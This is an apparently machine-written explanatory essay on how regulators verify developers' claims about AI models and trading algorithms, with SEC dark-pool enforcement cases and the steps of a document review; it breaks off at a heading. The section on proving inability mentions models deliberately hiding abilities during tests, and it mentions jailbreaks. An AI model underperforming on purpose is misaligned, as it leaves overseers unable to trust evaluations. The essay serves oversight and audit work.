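# How regulators can verify developer claims about what autonomous systems can and cannot do

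## What developers claim and why some claims are harder to check

Companies that build autonomous systems, such as stock-trading programs or general-purpose AI models, describe those systems to regulators. A *capability claim* is a developer's statement about what a system can or cannot do. *Verification* means checking that claim against evidence that does not rest on the developer's word alone.

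Financial regulators have been checking firms' claims about their automated systems for longer than AI regulators have. US and European rules on automated trading date from the 2010s, and regulators have since punished some firms whose descriptions of their own systems were false. Supervision of AI models is less extensive. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether the leading AI companies' safety and security claims are accurate.

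### Three kinds of claim

A developer may claim that a system can do something, or make a *limit claim* that it cannot. The developer may also make a *safeguard claim* that the system refuses to do it or that something stops it, whether or not the system has the ability.

All three appear in the opening summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. (A system card is an AI company's report on its tests and precautions when it releases a model.) Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not replace the rare experts whose scarcity holds back the development of new weapons. Finally, it stated that Fable, the public version, has safeguards that prevent it from performing certain tasks in biology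 and cybersecurity.

Trading firms make the same kinds of claim about their programs. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's markets regulator, expects a firm to show that its program can work correctly with the systems of the exchange it will trade on. The firm must also ensure that the program will not contribute to disorderly trading, even in a stressed market, which is a limit claim. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) also contains a safeguard claim, that at many firms an internal server checks each order and blocks any that breaches a limit before it leaves the firm.

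People easily mistake a safeguard claim for a limit claim, because in both cases an outsider sees only that the system does not do the task. For example, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as "the same underlying model", and vetted organisations can apply for the version with looser safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published when the first Fable launched in June, explains that questions on certain topics go to an older, weaker model, which answers instead. If a tester asked about virology and got a poor answer because of this routing, the answer would not show what Fable knows.

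Safeguards are also easy to change. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August Anthropic cut the number of biology blocks on Fable 5 by about 85 per cent because too many harmless questions were setting them off. The company still barred work in fields such as virology and toxicology. It had reasonable grounds for the change, but if a regulator had tested the blocks in June, the results would have been out of date by then.

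### Why "can" is easier to prove than "cannot"

One observed success proves that a system can do X, because the claim means only that at least one way of using the system leads to X. To prove that it cannot, testers would have to rule out every way of using it, including every wording of a request, set of tools, course of further training and number of attempts. These possibilities are endless and testers can try only a finite number, so failed attempts never prove that the system cannot do X. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) make this point in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, where they write that tests establish a lower bound on a system's abilities but no upper bound.

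A system can be capable of much more than a test shows. Barnett and Thiergart describe a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, exploited only 5 per cent of a set of buffer overflows, a common kind of software flaw. Another team then gave the same model better tools and working methods, and it exploited 71 per cent at the first attempt and all of them when allowed several. The improvement came from better *elicitation*, the effort to draw out a system's best performance. A developer who had written "cannot reliably exploit buffer overflows" after the first test would have made an honest mistake.

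By late 2026 specialists took it for granted that a claim of inability "is only as good as the effort spent asking", as *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) puts it. The paper adds a less familiar problem with the examiner. Any judge, human or machine, perceives some differences and misses others, so a judge can certify that two things differ but not that they are the same. More effort does not remove that limit if the examiner cannot perceive the relevant difference.

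The problem is worse when the system itself underperforms on purpose. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) point out in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that a model that hides an ability during a test leaves the same record as a model that never had it. They argue that observing behaviour can establish that a capability is present, but not that a hidden objective is absent.

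Limit claims can still be useful. Seth and Sankarapu accept that tests of behaviour are often adequate for narrow bounds where the stakes are moderate. Barnett and Thiergart allow, in principle, a further exception for deliberate misuse, where evaluators need only be better than attackers at getting dangerous work out of the model. Evaluators may have an advantage, such as a copy of the model without its safety training, but Barnett and Thiergart doubt that they met this standard in 2024. Both concessions shrink *E*. "The model cannot do X" becomes "a team with these skills, these tools and this much time did not get it to do X", which a regulator can check. The regulator can also use repeated trials under fixed conditions to estimate the chance of success.

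Safeguard claims fall between the other two kinds in how hard they are to check. A claim that a filter blocks every request for help with a weapon covers every possible request, so one successful evasion refutes it. Anthropic wrote that it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak (a way of getting round the safeguards) for Fable 5.1, but a search that finds nothing doesn't prove that no jailbreak exists. However, a filter is a component that someone designed, so an inspector can examine where it sits in the system and what passes through it, which isn't possible with an inability.

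Even a claim that a system "can" do a task needs care, because one success shows only that the system did it once, under those conditions. Customers usually want to know whether it will work reliably on their own untidy data. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) describes how benchmark scores can overstate or understate ability. Scores overstate ability when the test resembles the exercises on which developers train their models, or when it rewards guessing. A model that always guesses gains marks on a multiple-choice medical exam but becomes a worse adviser to a doctor. Scores understate ability when an agent gets stuck on something irrelevant to the task, such as a CAPTCHA, and nobody steps in to help.

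### The Riemann hypothesis: a checked result and an unchecked account

One claim about what an AI system can do came with unusually good evidence. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument.

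Checking the proof took a day and did not require anyone to trust Anthropic. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people compiled the files themselves. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem proved matched the statement of the Riemann hypothesis that experts had already written in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Several proof checkers, written by different programmers in different programming languages, then accepted the argument. They worked on an inert export of the proof, so malicious code in the original files could not have interfered. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran a separate check on university servers and published the scripts so that anyone can repeat it. Williams (2026) noted in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most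 famous problem* that the proof could be wrong only if all of the checking programs had unnoticed bugs at once.

Lean can check the proof, but not how much of the work the model did. The evidence for that is Alpöge's own letter, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge describes steering the work towards a combination of two ideas from a simpler setting, after which "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* says the result "seems to have required the expertise of the human guiding it". Anthropic did not reply to the magazine's request for comment. There is no particular reason to disbelieve Alpöge, but the account comes from an employee of the developer. A regulator who needed to know what Claude can do with little or no expert help would want the records of the sessions, or a repeat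 under supervision.

A check can cover only part of what an announcement claims. Alpöge wrote that a version of the proof in ordinary prose would run to more than 250,000 pages, but later admitted that the figure was a joke. Landymore (2026) reported in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the true length was about 60,000 pages. The false figure did not affect the proof's correctness, so a proof checker could not have caught it, even though it appeared in the same announcement as the theorem.

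The same problem also shows why failure is weak evidence of inability. In August an Anthropic employee had asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. It failed but made progress on a related question, and Anthropic said in *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) that it did not expect the techniques involved to lead to a proof. Howlett's *Scientific American* article, *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*, correctly reported that Claude could not prove the hypothesis. The proof arrived about three months later. The model may have been a newer version by then, and Alpöge's guidance was part of the effort, so the sequence does not show that the August model had the ability all along. It does show that a failed attempt can soon stop being a good reason to conclude that a system cannot do something.

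### Why a developer might misstate

Customers and investors pay for ability, which gives developers a reason to describe their systems generously. They can do so without lying, by choosing which results to publish or by tuning the product to the test. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists selective reporting of high-scoring runs among the problems that stable outside access would prevent. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* warns that competition on benchmarks pushes developers towards whatever raises scores, whether or not it makes the system more useful.

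With regulators, by contrast, developers have an incentive to understate any ability that looks dangerous, because such a finding can delay a release or bring restrictions. The precautions also annoy paying users. At launch, Fable 5's safeguards interrupted some harmless requests, in a product whose selling point was its ability. Understatement is tempting because it is easy. A developer who wants a reassuring result can test less hard and truthfully report that the model failed, even though the failure doesn't prove that the model lacks the ability. Brundage and colleagues observe that outsiders who see only the published summary usually cannot tell whether the company softened or withheld an unwelcome finding, and they describe reliance on such summaries as letting companies grade "their own homework".

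Developers' incentives are a reason to check their claims, but do not prove that anyone has misreported. Developers sometimes disclose information against their own interests. In the Fable 5.1 system card, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents. A developer could also have reason to exaggerate a danger, because a reputation for alarming power may help to sell a product.

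### The checks and the access they need

A regulator can check a claim in roughly six ways. It can read the developer's documents and question the staff, including about any *self-assessment*, the firm's own written review of whether it meets the rules. It can test the system in a *sandbox*, a controlled environment separate from the real world. It can inspect the source code or, for an AI model, the *model weights*, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. It can confirm that the system in use is the same one that was checked, and it can monitor the system after release. Finally, it can demand an *attestation*, a formal signed statement that makes the signer liable to penalties if it is false. An *independent assessor*, a person or body outside the developer, may do some of this work.

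Each check depends on how much the developer lets the checker see. Charnock and colleagues define three levels of access to a model, and Brundage and colleagues also count company records and staff interviews as forms of access.

| Access | What the assessor gets | What it is good for |
|---|---|---|
| Documents and interviews | Internal test results, training and governance records, answers from staff | Finding gaps in the developer's own testing; the assessor still depends on what the firm wrote down or chooses to say |
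| Black-box | Inputs and outputs only, sometimes with the model's written reasoning | Showing that a system can do something; weak support for "cannot" |
| Grey-box | A limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities behind each word | More precise measurement from the same number of tests |
| White-box | The internals, including weights, with the ability to train the model further | The strongest elicitation, at the greatest risk of leaks |

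Black-box access varies in what it lets an assessor measure. An assessor who queries the public version of a model tests its abilities and safeguards together, while one who receives a version without refusals or filters can measure the abilities alone. Assessors may also have little time. Charnock and colleagues note that two respected outside bodies, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, had less than a week to examine Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies to give evaluators "appropriate" access but does not spell out what that means.

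Developers can fairly object to opening everything, because an assessor with deep access could leak trade secrets or learn how to defeat the safeguards. Charnock and colleagues think confidentiality agreements, on-site reading rooms and controlled interfaces can mostly address these risks, since other industries already use them. Brundage and colleagues are more cautious about what such access could achieve for now. They propose four levels of assurance, the highest of which would let an auditor rule out significant deception by the company, but they judge the top two levels not yet feasible.

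### Four terms from trading

A trading algorithm is a computer program that decides when to send an order to a market, at what price and in what quantity, with little or no human involvement. Some carry out a large order gradually for a client such as a pension fund. Others trade a firm's own money many times a second, and these firms account for much of the trading in the busiest markets.

A *dark pool* is a private trading venue that does not display orders before they are executed. An investor who wants to sell a million shares might use one because displaying the order would lower the price before the sale was complete. This secrecy also prevents customers from seeing how the venue matches their orders or who else is trading there, so they have to rely on the operator's description.

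*RTS 6*, an EU technical standard kept in UK rules after Brexit, sets out how firms must test, control and review their trading algorithms. A firm must test a program before using it, introduce it in a controlled way, set limits on its orders and watch for market abuse. The firm must also assess itself against the standard. The FCA began its 2025 review of ten trading firms with those self-assessments.

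The *Market Access Rule*, Rule 15c3-5 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, applies to brokers, the firms whose connections carry orders to an exchange. A broker must have controls that stop orders above preset financial limits, or orders that look like mistakes, before they reach the market. Its chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule. The certificate is a safeguard claim signed by a named person. The broker keeps it in its own records, which the regulator can inspect, but does not file it with the regulator.

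### How far the comparison with trading goes

AI companies and trading firms are most alike in knowing more about their systems than the people who inspect them, and the AI companies' advantage is probably larger. Trading firms keep their code private, and most of those in the FCA's review also tested it in simulators they had built themselves. Firms that bought algorithms from a vendor relied on the vendor's testing, and some did not understand well how the algorithms had been developed. The FCA even found compliance departments that lacked the technical knowledge to challenge their own traders, and a regulator is further removed from the code than they are.

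Trading programs and AI systems both act quickly and change often. A trading program acts faster than any supervisor can intervene, and its owner modifies it constantly. Firms therefore need a working definition of a *material change*, meaning a modification large enough to alter the system's behaviour or risk, after which earlier checks may no longer hold. Most of the firms that the FCA examined had such a definition. For AI, Brundage and colleagues warn that audit findings may become misleading within days or weeks, as the model, its surrounding software and its users' habits change.

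The comparison weakens when it comes to what there is to check. A trading algorithm has a narrow purpose, and many firms keep an inventory that describes each program's intended behaviour and the markets where it runs. The algorithm can act on the outside world only by placing, changing or cancelling orders, so a firm can screen all of its actions at a single point. The market keeps a timed record of the actions that reach it, which an investigator can later compare with the firm's description.

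A general AI model has no fixed list of purposes. The same system writes poems, repairs software and answers questions about chemistry, and its developer learns of some uses only when customers find them. Much of the harm it could contribute to would happen elsewhere, in a laboratory or on somebody else's network, where no central body such as a stock exchange would record it. Most logs of the model's conversations belong to the developer or its customers, and if the developer has published the weights, anyone can run the model on a private machine without keeping logs.

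## Trading firms whose descriptions did not match their algorithms

Between 2011 and 2017 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) penalised at least six firms for misdescribing their automated trading systems. In unusually detailed published orders, the SEC compares what each firm told its clients with what its software and staff did, quoting internal emails and counting the trades affected.

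Barclays and ITG admitted the facts. The other four firms settled without admitting or denying them, and no court has tested the SEC's findings against those four.

| System | Period of the conduct | SEC order | Paid to the SEC | Admitted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline, a dark pool | 2004–2010 | October 2011 | $1 million, plus $100,000 from each of two executives | No |
| UBS ATS, a dark pool | 2008–2012 | January 2015 | $14.5 million | No |
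| POSIT, ITG's dark pool | 2010–2011 | August 2015 | $20.3 million | Yes |
| LX, Barclays' dark pool | 2011–2014 | January 2016 | $35 million | Yes |
| Crossfinder, Credit Suisse's dark pool | 2008–2014 | January 2016 | $44.3 million | No |
| Light Pool, another Credit Suisse venue | 2011–2014 | January 2016 | $10 million | No |
| FastFill and SmartProvide, two Citadel Securities algorithms | 2007–2010 | January 2017 | $22.6 million | No |

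### Form ATS, the description on file

US law calls dark pools and similar private venues "alternative trading systems". Under rules the SEC adopted in 1998, such a venue need not register as an exchange if it meets certain conditions, including describing its operations to the SEC on *Form ATS*. The venue must file the form at least 20 days before it opens and amend it at least 20 days before any material change. If the venue discovers that something in the form was wrong when filed, it must promptly correct the error.

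Form ATS was confidential at the time of these cases, so only the SEC saw it. Subscribers, the brokers and investors who traded in the pool, saw the marketing material and sometimes a user manual. A firm could therefore tell the SEC and its subscribers different things, and no subscriber could compare the two accounts.

### Citadel Securities and the two price feeds

When a small investor places an order to buy shares, the broker often passes it to a wholesaler. The wholesaler usually uses a program to decide whether to sell the investor shares from its own account or look for them elsewhere. By 2017 Citadel Securities, one of the largest wholesalers, handled about 35 per cent of the shares that retail investors traded in the United States.

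The SEC (2017) found that from late 2007 to January 2010 Citadel Securities misled some of its broker clients about how it priced these trades. The firm had told them in writing that a market order was an order to trade "at the best offer (bid) price currently available in the marketplace". The best offer is the lowest price at which anyone will sell, and the best bid is the highest at which anyone will buy. In the SEC's view, this wording suggested that the firm would give the customer the best price it could see, or try to get it.

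Citadel Securities could see prices from two sources. One was a public feed, which collects the best quotation from each exchange and publishes the best bid and offer in the country. The other was a set of direct feeds that the firm bought from some of the exchanges. These were faster, because at the start of 2010 the public feed took four or five thousandths of a second to combine its data. They also included quotations for fewer than 100 shares, which the public feed left out. The two sources therefore sometimes showed different prices for the same share.

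An algorithm called FastFill acted when a direct feed showed a better price than the public feed. If an investor wanted to buy when the best offer was $10.01 on the public feed and $10.00 on a direct feed, FastFill immediately sold the investor shares from the firm's own account at $10.01, often minus a small discount. It neither gave the investor the $10.00 price nor tried to find shares at that price. The SEC gives a tenth of a cent as an example of the discount. The investor would then have paid $10.009, nine-tenths of a cent more than the price on the direct feed.

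For less than 7 per cent of the shares that FastFill filled, the firm simultaneously sent its own order to the market to get the better price for itself. About 55 per cent of these orders succeeded in full or in part.

Many of the larger orders did better with FastFill than they would have in the open market, because it filled the whole order even when few shares were on offer at the quoted price. Many smaller orders did worse, because enough shares were displayed in the open market at the better price to fill all or most of them.

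The second algorithm, SmartProvide, acted when the public feed showed a better price than at least one direct feed. If the public offer was $10.01 and a direct feed showed $10.02, SmartProvide displayed an order to buy at a lower price, such as $10.00, instead of filling the customer's order at $10.01 or sending it out to buy at that price. It then waited for a maximum of one to five seconds, depending on the size of the order. About 18 per cent of the shares traded at the displayed price, which saved the customer at least a cent a share. The program then had to determine again how to handle the rest, and the price could have moved by then. Some customers got a worse price than they would have without SmartProvide.

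Between June 2008 and January 2010, the FastFill algorithm filled about 2.7 million retail orders, all at the best public price or better at the moment of the trade. A regulator who compared those trades with public prices would have found nothing wrong. To detect the mismatch, the regulator would have had to know which exchanges' direct feeds the firm was using and compare the trades with those feeds.

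Those 2.7 million orders made up 0.4 per cent of the firm's order flow. Robert Cohen, an enforcement official, said in an SEC (2017) press release that the two algorithms were a small part of the business but still affected millions of orders because of the firm's size.

About 70 brokers were clients at the time. The investors behind them had no direct contact with Citadel Securities, so they depended on what their brokers understood. The case involved no Form ATS because it did not concern a dark pool and the misleading statements went to clients. The SEC does not explain in its order how it discovered the mismatch. It published the order seven years after the conduct ended and about nine after it began, and the firm had stopped using both algorithms by then.

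The SEC relied on section 17(a)(2) of the Securities Act, under which a negligent misstatement is enough, so it did not have to show that anyone meant to deceive the brokers. All seven orders cite the same section. A finding that a firm violated it establishes that the description was misleading, but not that the people who wrote it knew it was.

### Barclays LX

Large investors worry that fast traders will detect their orders and trade ahead of them. If a pension fund is buying a million shares, a trader who notices can buy some first and sell them to the fund at a higher price. Dark pools competed by promising protection from such traders. Many of these traders were high-frequency trading firms, which use algorithms to profit from very small, brief price movements.

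Barclays' protection was a tool called Liquidity Profiling. It sorted subscribers into six categories, from 0 for the most aggressive trading to 5 for the least, and let each subscriber refuse to trade with chosen categories. Barclays also told subscribers that the tool allowed its staff to "continuously police the trading activity in LX" and that it ran surveillance reports every week. Whether these safeguard claims were true depended as much on what the staff did as on the software.

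According to the SEC's findings, reprinted in Singer (2016), *FULL TEXT Barclays and Credit Suisse SEC Dark Pools Settlement*, Barclays did not continuously police its dark pool with the tools it advertised and generally did not run the weekly reports between December 2011 and June 2014. It also overrode the ratings by hand. Most overrides moved a subscriber into a more aggressive category, which gave others more protection. But Barclays sometimes moved subscribers, including its own market-making desk, from aggressive categories (0 and 1) to less aggressive ones (4 and 5). As a result, investors who had chosen not to trade with aggressive firms traded with them anyway.

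Barclays' sales presentation also contained a falsehood that anyone with the data could have caught. From October 2012 it included a bubble chart of the pool's "top 100 participants", but Barclays had deleted the bubble for its largest aggressive subscriber and kept the footnote about the top 100. In April 2014 it changed the footnote to say that the data came from that year, but still left out the bubble. Barclays also told a subscriber that it used direct price feeds for the "major exchanges", although LX never had one from the New York Stock Exchange.

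Subscribers relied on these statements. Barclays also failed to amend its Form ATS with the SEC to disclose that it overrode the ratings. The SEC also found that Barclays broke the Market Access Rule because it lacked controls reasonably designed to stop orders that exceeded its credit and capital limits.

Barclays began to correct some of the problems after an internal audit in December 2013, according to SEC Actions' *SEC, NYAG Sanction Three Dark Pools*. The public learned of them in June 2014, two and a half years after the conduct began, when New York's attorney general sued the bank. The lawsuit came amid the uproar over *Flash Boys*, Michael Lewis's book about high-frequency trading, according to Fortune's *Barclays, Credit Suisse to Settle With SEC in 'Dark Pool' Investigations* (2016). Barclays tried and failed to have the suit dismissed, then settled with the SEC and the attorney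 general. It paid New York a further $35 million and agreed to bring in an outside consultant.

### Credit Suisse: Crossfinder and Light Pool

Credit Suisse offered a similar protection, called alpha scoring, in Crossfinder. It rated subscribers by measures such as how prices moved in the seconds after their trades, and put them in categories that other subscribers could avoid. From December 2010 to March 2014, the bank told clients that the method was objective and transparent, and that it categorised subscribers every month. In answers to several clients' questionnaires in 2011, it denied classifying traders subjectively by general client type.

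The SEC (2016) found that, before scoring, staff used their own judgement to sort subscribers into groups such as brokers, retail and institutional investors. A subscriber's group influenced which measures went into its score and which other factors counted. Staff could also set a score aside if they thought it "biased", and they sometimes compared subscribers with others in the same group instead of applying the numerical thresholds. As a result, some high-frequency firms whose scores fell in the most harmful range, "Opportunistic", did not receive that label. The bank also did not categorise every subscriber monthly.

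Credit Suisse also told clients that it scored subscribers, but it scored the separate identifiers under which a subscriber sent orders. If one of a subscriber's identifiers was rated Opportunistic, the subscriber could still use its others to trade with clients who had asked to avoid such firms.

The SEC faulted Crossfinder's Form ATS for not disclosing that Crossfinder sent subscribers' order information to two other Credit Suisse programs. From at least April 2008, these programs received the stock, size and price of waiting orders. One was the router that decided where to send clients' orders. The other used the information to advertise some of the orders to the routers of two stock exchanges, to attract someone to trade with. Credit Suisse told a small percentage of subscribers about the transfer to the router. It told no subscribers that the second program received their order information,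 although a limited number did learn that the bank advertised orders in this way.

The bank also told clients that its router favoured venues only for the quality of their trades, but at certain stages the router followed a list with Crossfinder at the top. A separate technology, Crosslink, alerted two high-frequency firms to clients' orders, and the reports clients received attributed the resulting trades to external brokers. Crosslink carried out about 19 million trades before the bank shut it down in December 2012.

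Credit Suisse made similar promises about Light Pool, which was not a dark pool because it displayed its best prices. In January 2011 the bank announced that an objective formula would identify opportunistic traders, and in March it told clients that these traders would be "kicked out". The SEC (2016) found that Light Pool was fully operational by June 2011, but that the bank did not apply the formula to anyone until June 2012. The bank was still testing the formula during that year.

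Once the bank started using the formula, it favored subscribers who connected to Light Pool directly over those who reached it through Credit Suisse's own algorithms. Staff telephoned direct subscribers mid-month if their scores were slipping, and let suspended ones return after they promised to improve. One global financial institution had a single identifier blocked and kept trading through 17 others. The bank gave no warning or second chance to subscribers who came through its algorithms, although the algorithms had caused their bad scores. It blocked 45 of these subscribers' identifiers, including some belonging to firms that managed money for long-term investors, for whom it had advertised Light Pool.

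The SEC, like Credit Suisse's clients, was relying on an inaccurate description of a safeguard that for a year did not exist. In June 2011 the bank filed an expanded description of the formula on Form ATS without saying that the formula was not yet in use. It also wrote that suspended subscribers could improve and return, which was false for those who came through the bank's algorithms, and did not mention that a subscriber could continue under another identifier.

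An SEC staff examination led to the investigation of Credit Suisse, according to the SEC's *Barclays, Credit Suisse Charged With Dark Pool Violations* (2016). The orders came nearly eight years after Crossfinder began sharing order information and about five years after the first statements about Light Pool. The bank paid New York a further $30 million.

### Pipeline, ITG and UBS

Pipeline ran a dark pool for large investors and advertised that it brought "natural" buyers and sellers together, away from predatory traders. It told its sales staff to say that it had no trading desk of its own trying to exploit customers' orders. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Pipeline Trading Systems LLC* (2011), the usual counterparty was a firm that Pipeline owned. This affiliate took part in 97.5 per cent of the volume in the four months after the pool's September 2004 launch, and in about 80 per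 cent up to the end of 2009. It tried to guess whether a customer was buying or selling, traded in the same direction in other markets, and then filled the customer's order.

Pipeline renamed the affiliate to hide the connection, after its research director wrote that the new name "should sound like a technology firm". Most customer contracts mentioned that unspecified affiliates might trade in the pool, but not that one of them did most of the trading. Form ATS requires a venue to name any entity involved in its operation, but Pipeline left the affiliate out until March 2010, five and a half years after the launch. The SEC's October 2011 order named the firm, its chief executive and its chairman, and each paid a fine, as The TRADE's *SEC fines Pipeline for "misleading" institutions over use of prop desk* reported.

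ITG, a broker that ran a dark pool called POSIT, described itself as "agency-only", meaning that it traded only for clients. In April 2010 it secretly started Project Omega, a desk that traded for ITG itself. In an example given by the SEC (2015), Omega sees on a live internal feed that a client's algorithm wants to buy a share whose best bid is $10.00 and best offer is $10.02. Omega buys the share elsewhere at $10.00, then sells it to the client in POSIT at $10.02. Omega traded 1.3 billion shares, about 262 million of them with POSIT's subscribers, and brought in only about $2.1 million.

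ITG's own compliance department was also given a false description. Its written rules barred Omega from information about clients' orders, but the executive in charge misrepresented to the department how the desk worked. The department and senior managers learned the truth in December 2010, after about eight months, when the executive admitted it. They suspended the desk but let it restart within weeks without the two live feeds. The desk still knew who POSIT's subscribers were, and ITG still did not tell clients or the SEC. The desk closed in July 2011, four years before the SEC's order, and ITG never disclosed it on Form ATS.

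UBS made its false statement in Form ATS itself, where it wrote that its pool would accept "[o]nly orders priced in penny increments" and screen out others. SEC rules forbid venues to accept most orders priced in fractions of a cent, because a trader could then jump the queue by offering a trivial amount more. The SEC (2015) found that the pool accepted hundreds of millions of the forbidden orders between May 2008 and March 2011. Some came from coding errors, one of which UBS left in place for months because it was about to replace the software. Others came from an order type, PrimaryPegPlus, that UBS had approved and pitched mainly to market makers and high-frequency firms.

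UBS's user manual explained PrimaryPegPlus with the example of an order priced at $50.002. Anyone who compared the manual with UBS's Form ATS would have seen that the two contradicted each other. The form requires firms to attach the manual, but UBS had not done so and had stated that no subscriber manual existed.

The pool also had a hidden filter that prevented some traders' orders from trading against those of clients who used UBS's algorithms. The manual described order priority by price and time but did not mention the filter. In September 2010 one employee suggested telling an affected firm about it, and a colleague refused because it "raises too many questions". UBS did not tell all subscribers until July 2012. SEC examiners identified PrimaryPegPlus and questioned whether it was legal. UBS withdrew it in March 2011, nine months after launch, and the SEC published its order nearly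 four years later.

### Madoff: records that examiners did not compare

SEC examiners found UBS's order type, but examinations can also fail when the evidence is readily available. Bernard Madoff, a New York broker whose investment business collapsed in December 2008, had been paying existing clients with money from new ones while sending them statements of trades he had never made. Although no program behaved differently from its description, the case is relevant here because the SEC had a description of trading activity and did not check it against anyone else's records.

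In a 2009 report, *Investigation of Failure of the SEC to Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme*, SEC Inspector General H. David Kotz found that the agency had received six substantive complaints and carried out three examinations and two investigations without ever verifying Madoff's trading with an independent third party. In one examination, staff drafted a letter asking the brokers' self-regulatory body for trading data, but never sent it because they thought the data would take too long to review.

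Madoff later told Kotz that he had expected to be caught in 2006, after he gave investigators his account number at the Depository Trust Company, the central record-keeper for US shares. He assumed they would call the company and learn that the shares were not there. Reading more of Madoff's own documents would not have replaced that call, because he could forge them.

### Five kinds of mismatch and the checks that would have caught them

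These cases involved five kinds of problem, and several firms had more than one at once. Some of the checks that would have exposed these problems cost much more than others.

A *rare branch* is a part of a program that runs only in unusual conditions, as FastFill and SmartProvide did. Sampling can miss it. If FastFill handled 0.4 per cent of orders, the chance that a random sample of 100 contained none of its trades was 0.996 to the power of 100, or about 67 per cent. With 1,000 orders, the chance falls to about 2 per cent. But a larger sample would not have helped an inspector who compared the trades with public prices, because FastFill's trades passed that test. The inspector needed to replay the orders against the direct feeds, or read the code to see what it did when the direct feeds and public prices differed. A simulator with only one price feed would never have triggered FastFill.

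In a *human override*, a person changes the result of a program that may itself work exactly as described. An inspector at Barclays would have found the overrides by comparing the category that Liquidity Profiling assigned to each subscriber with the category actually in force, but not by reading the tool's code. Barclays (2026) now publishes a count of overrides in its monthly summaries for LX and reported none for July 2026, though the figure comes from its own records.

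Credit Suisse's scoring would have been harder to check in this way, because staff also chose what went into the score. But an objective method should give the same result whoever applies it, so an inspector could have asked two people to categorise the same subscribers separately, using the same trading data and the written method. If their results differed, the method depended partly on judgement.

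Sometimes the firm has described a *process never run*. This is the easiest mismatch to catch, because a process that runs leaves records. Barclays should have had about 130 weekly surveillance reports by June 2014, and an inspector could have asked for any ten of them. An inspector who asked for Light Pool's list of subscribers in each category in, say, January 2012 would have found that no subscriber had yet been assigned a category. Inspectors can make the same kind of request of an AI developer that claims to review its model's conversations for misuse every week.

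An undisclosed affiliate can be invisible in the code. Pipeline's matching engine could pair orders correctly without showing who owned the firm on the other side. An inspector could have found Pipeline's affiliate by adding up the volume in the trade records by counterparty and checking who owned the largest one. ITG's Omega was smaller, so an inspector there would have done better to ask who could see clients' live orders and why. At least 140 employees, including three hourly interns, had access to subscribers' confidential trading information.

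An *outdated description* may have been accurate when the firm wrote it. Credit Suisse changed how it applied the Light Pool formula in the autumn of 2012 but did not describe the changes on Form ATS until February 2014. UBS raised the minimum price improvement for PrimaryPegPlus orders in August 2010 and did not amend its form. An inspector can catch this by comparing the filing with the firm's current manual and its record of software changes. UBS's description of its penny pricing was wrong for longer, but comparing it with the manual would have exposed that error too.

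The SEC has since made part of this comparison possible for outsiders. Its *Regulation of NMS Stock Alternative Trading Systems* (2018) requires venues that trade exchange-listed shares to publicly file Form ATS-N, which the SEC reviews and can declare ineffective. Subscribers can now check a venue's filing against its manual and sales presentation.

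## Checking documents and self-assessments

A regulator checking a developer's claims usually starts with the developer's existing documents. Reading them takes fewer resources than testing and requires no access to the running system, so a small team can cover many firms. This review can reveal that a claim has no evidence, that two of the firm's own accounts conflict, or that nobody at the firm considered the question, but it is much less useful for showing that a claim is true.

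### The steps of a review

A thorough review has six steps:

1. *Obtain the self-assessment*, along with the policies and test reports that it cites.
2. *Check the coverage.* The reviewer lists every requirement in the rules and looks for the passage that answers it. A requirement with no passage is a gap, however good the rest may be.
3. *Trace each conclusion to its evidence.* "We test all algorithms before release" should lead to a test report with a date, a version number and a result.
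4. *Request raw data*, such as logs or complete sets of results, because a summary contains only what its author chose to include.
5. *Interview staff*, including the people who do the work as well as those who wrote the document.
6. *Compare with outside records* that the firm did not create and cannot edit, such as an exchange's log of orders.

A rule on stress testing shows how the steps fit together. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) is the EU's financial markets regulator. According to ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), a trading firm must show that its systems could process twice its highest volume of the previous six months. Suppose a firm claims to comply, citing a test in which its system handled 10 million messages in a day. The reviewer asks for the daily logs and finds that the firm's busiest day had 6 million messages, so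 the test should have reached 12 million. An engineer explains that the firm ran the test before that busy day and never repeated it. If the firm had left messages out of its logs, the reviewer would find the discrepancy by comparing them with the exchange's own count.

In this example the reviewer has shown that the firm's claim lacked support, but not that the system would fail at 12 million messages.

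### The yearly self-assessment in trading

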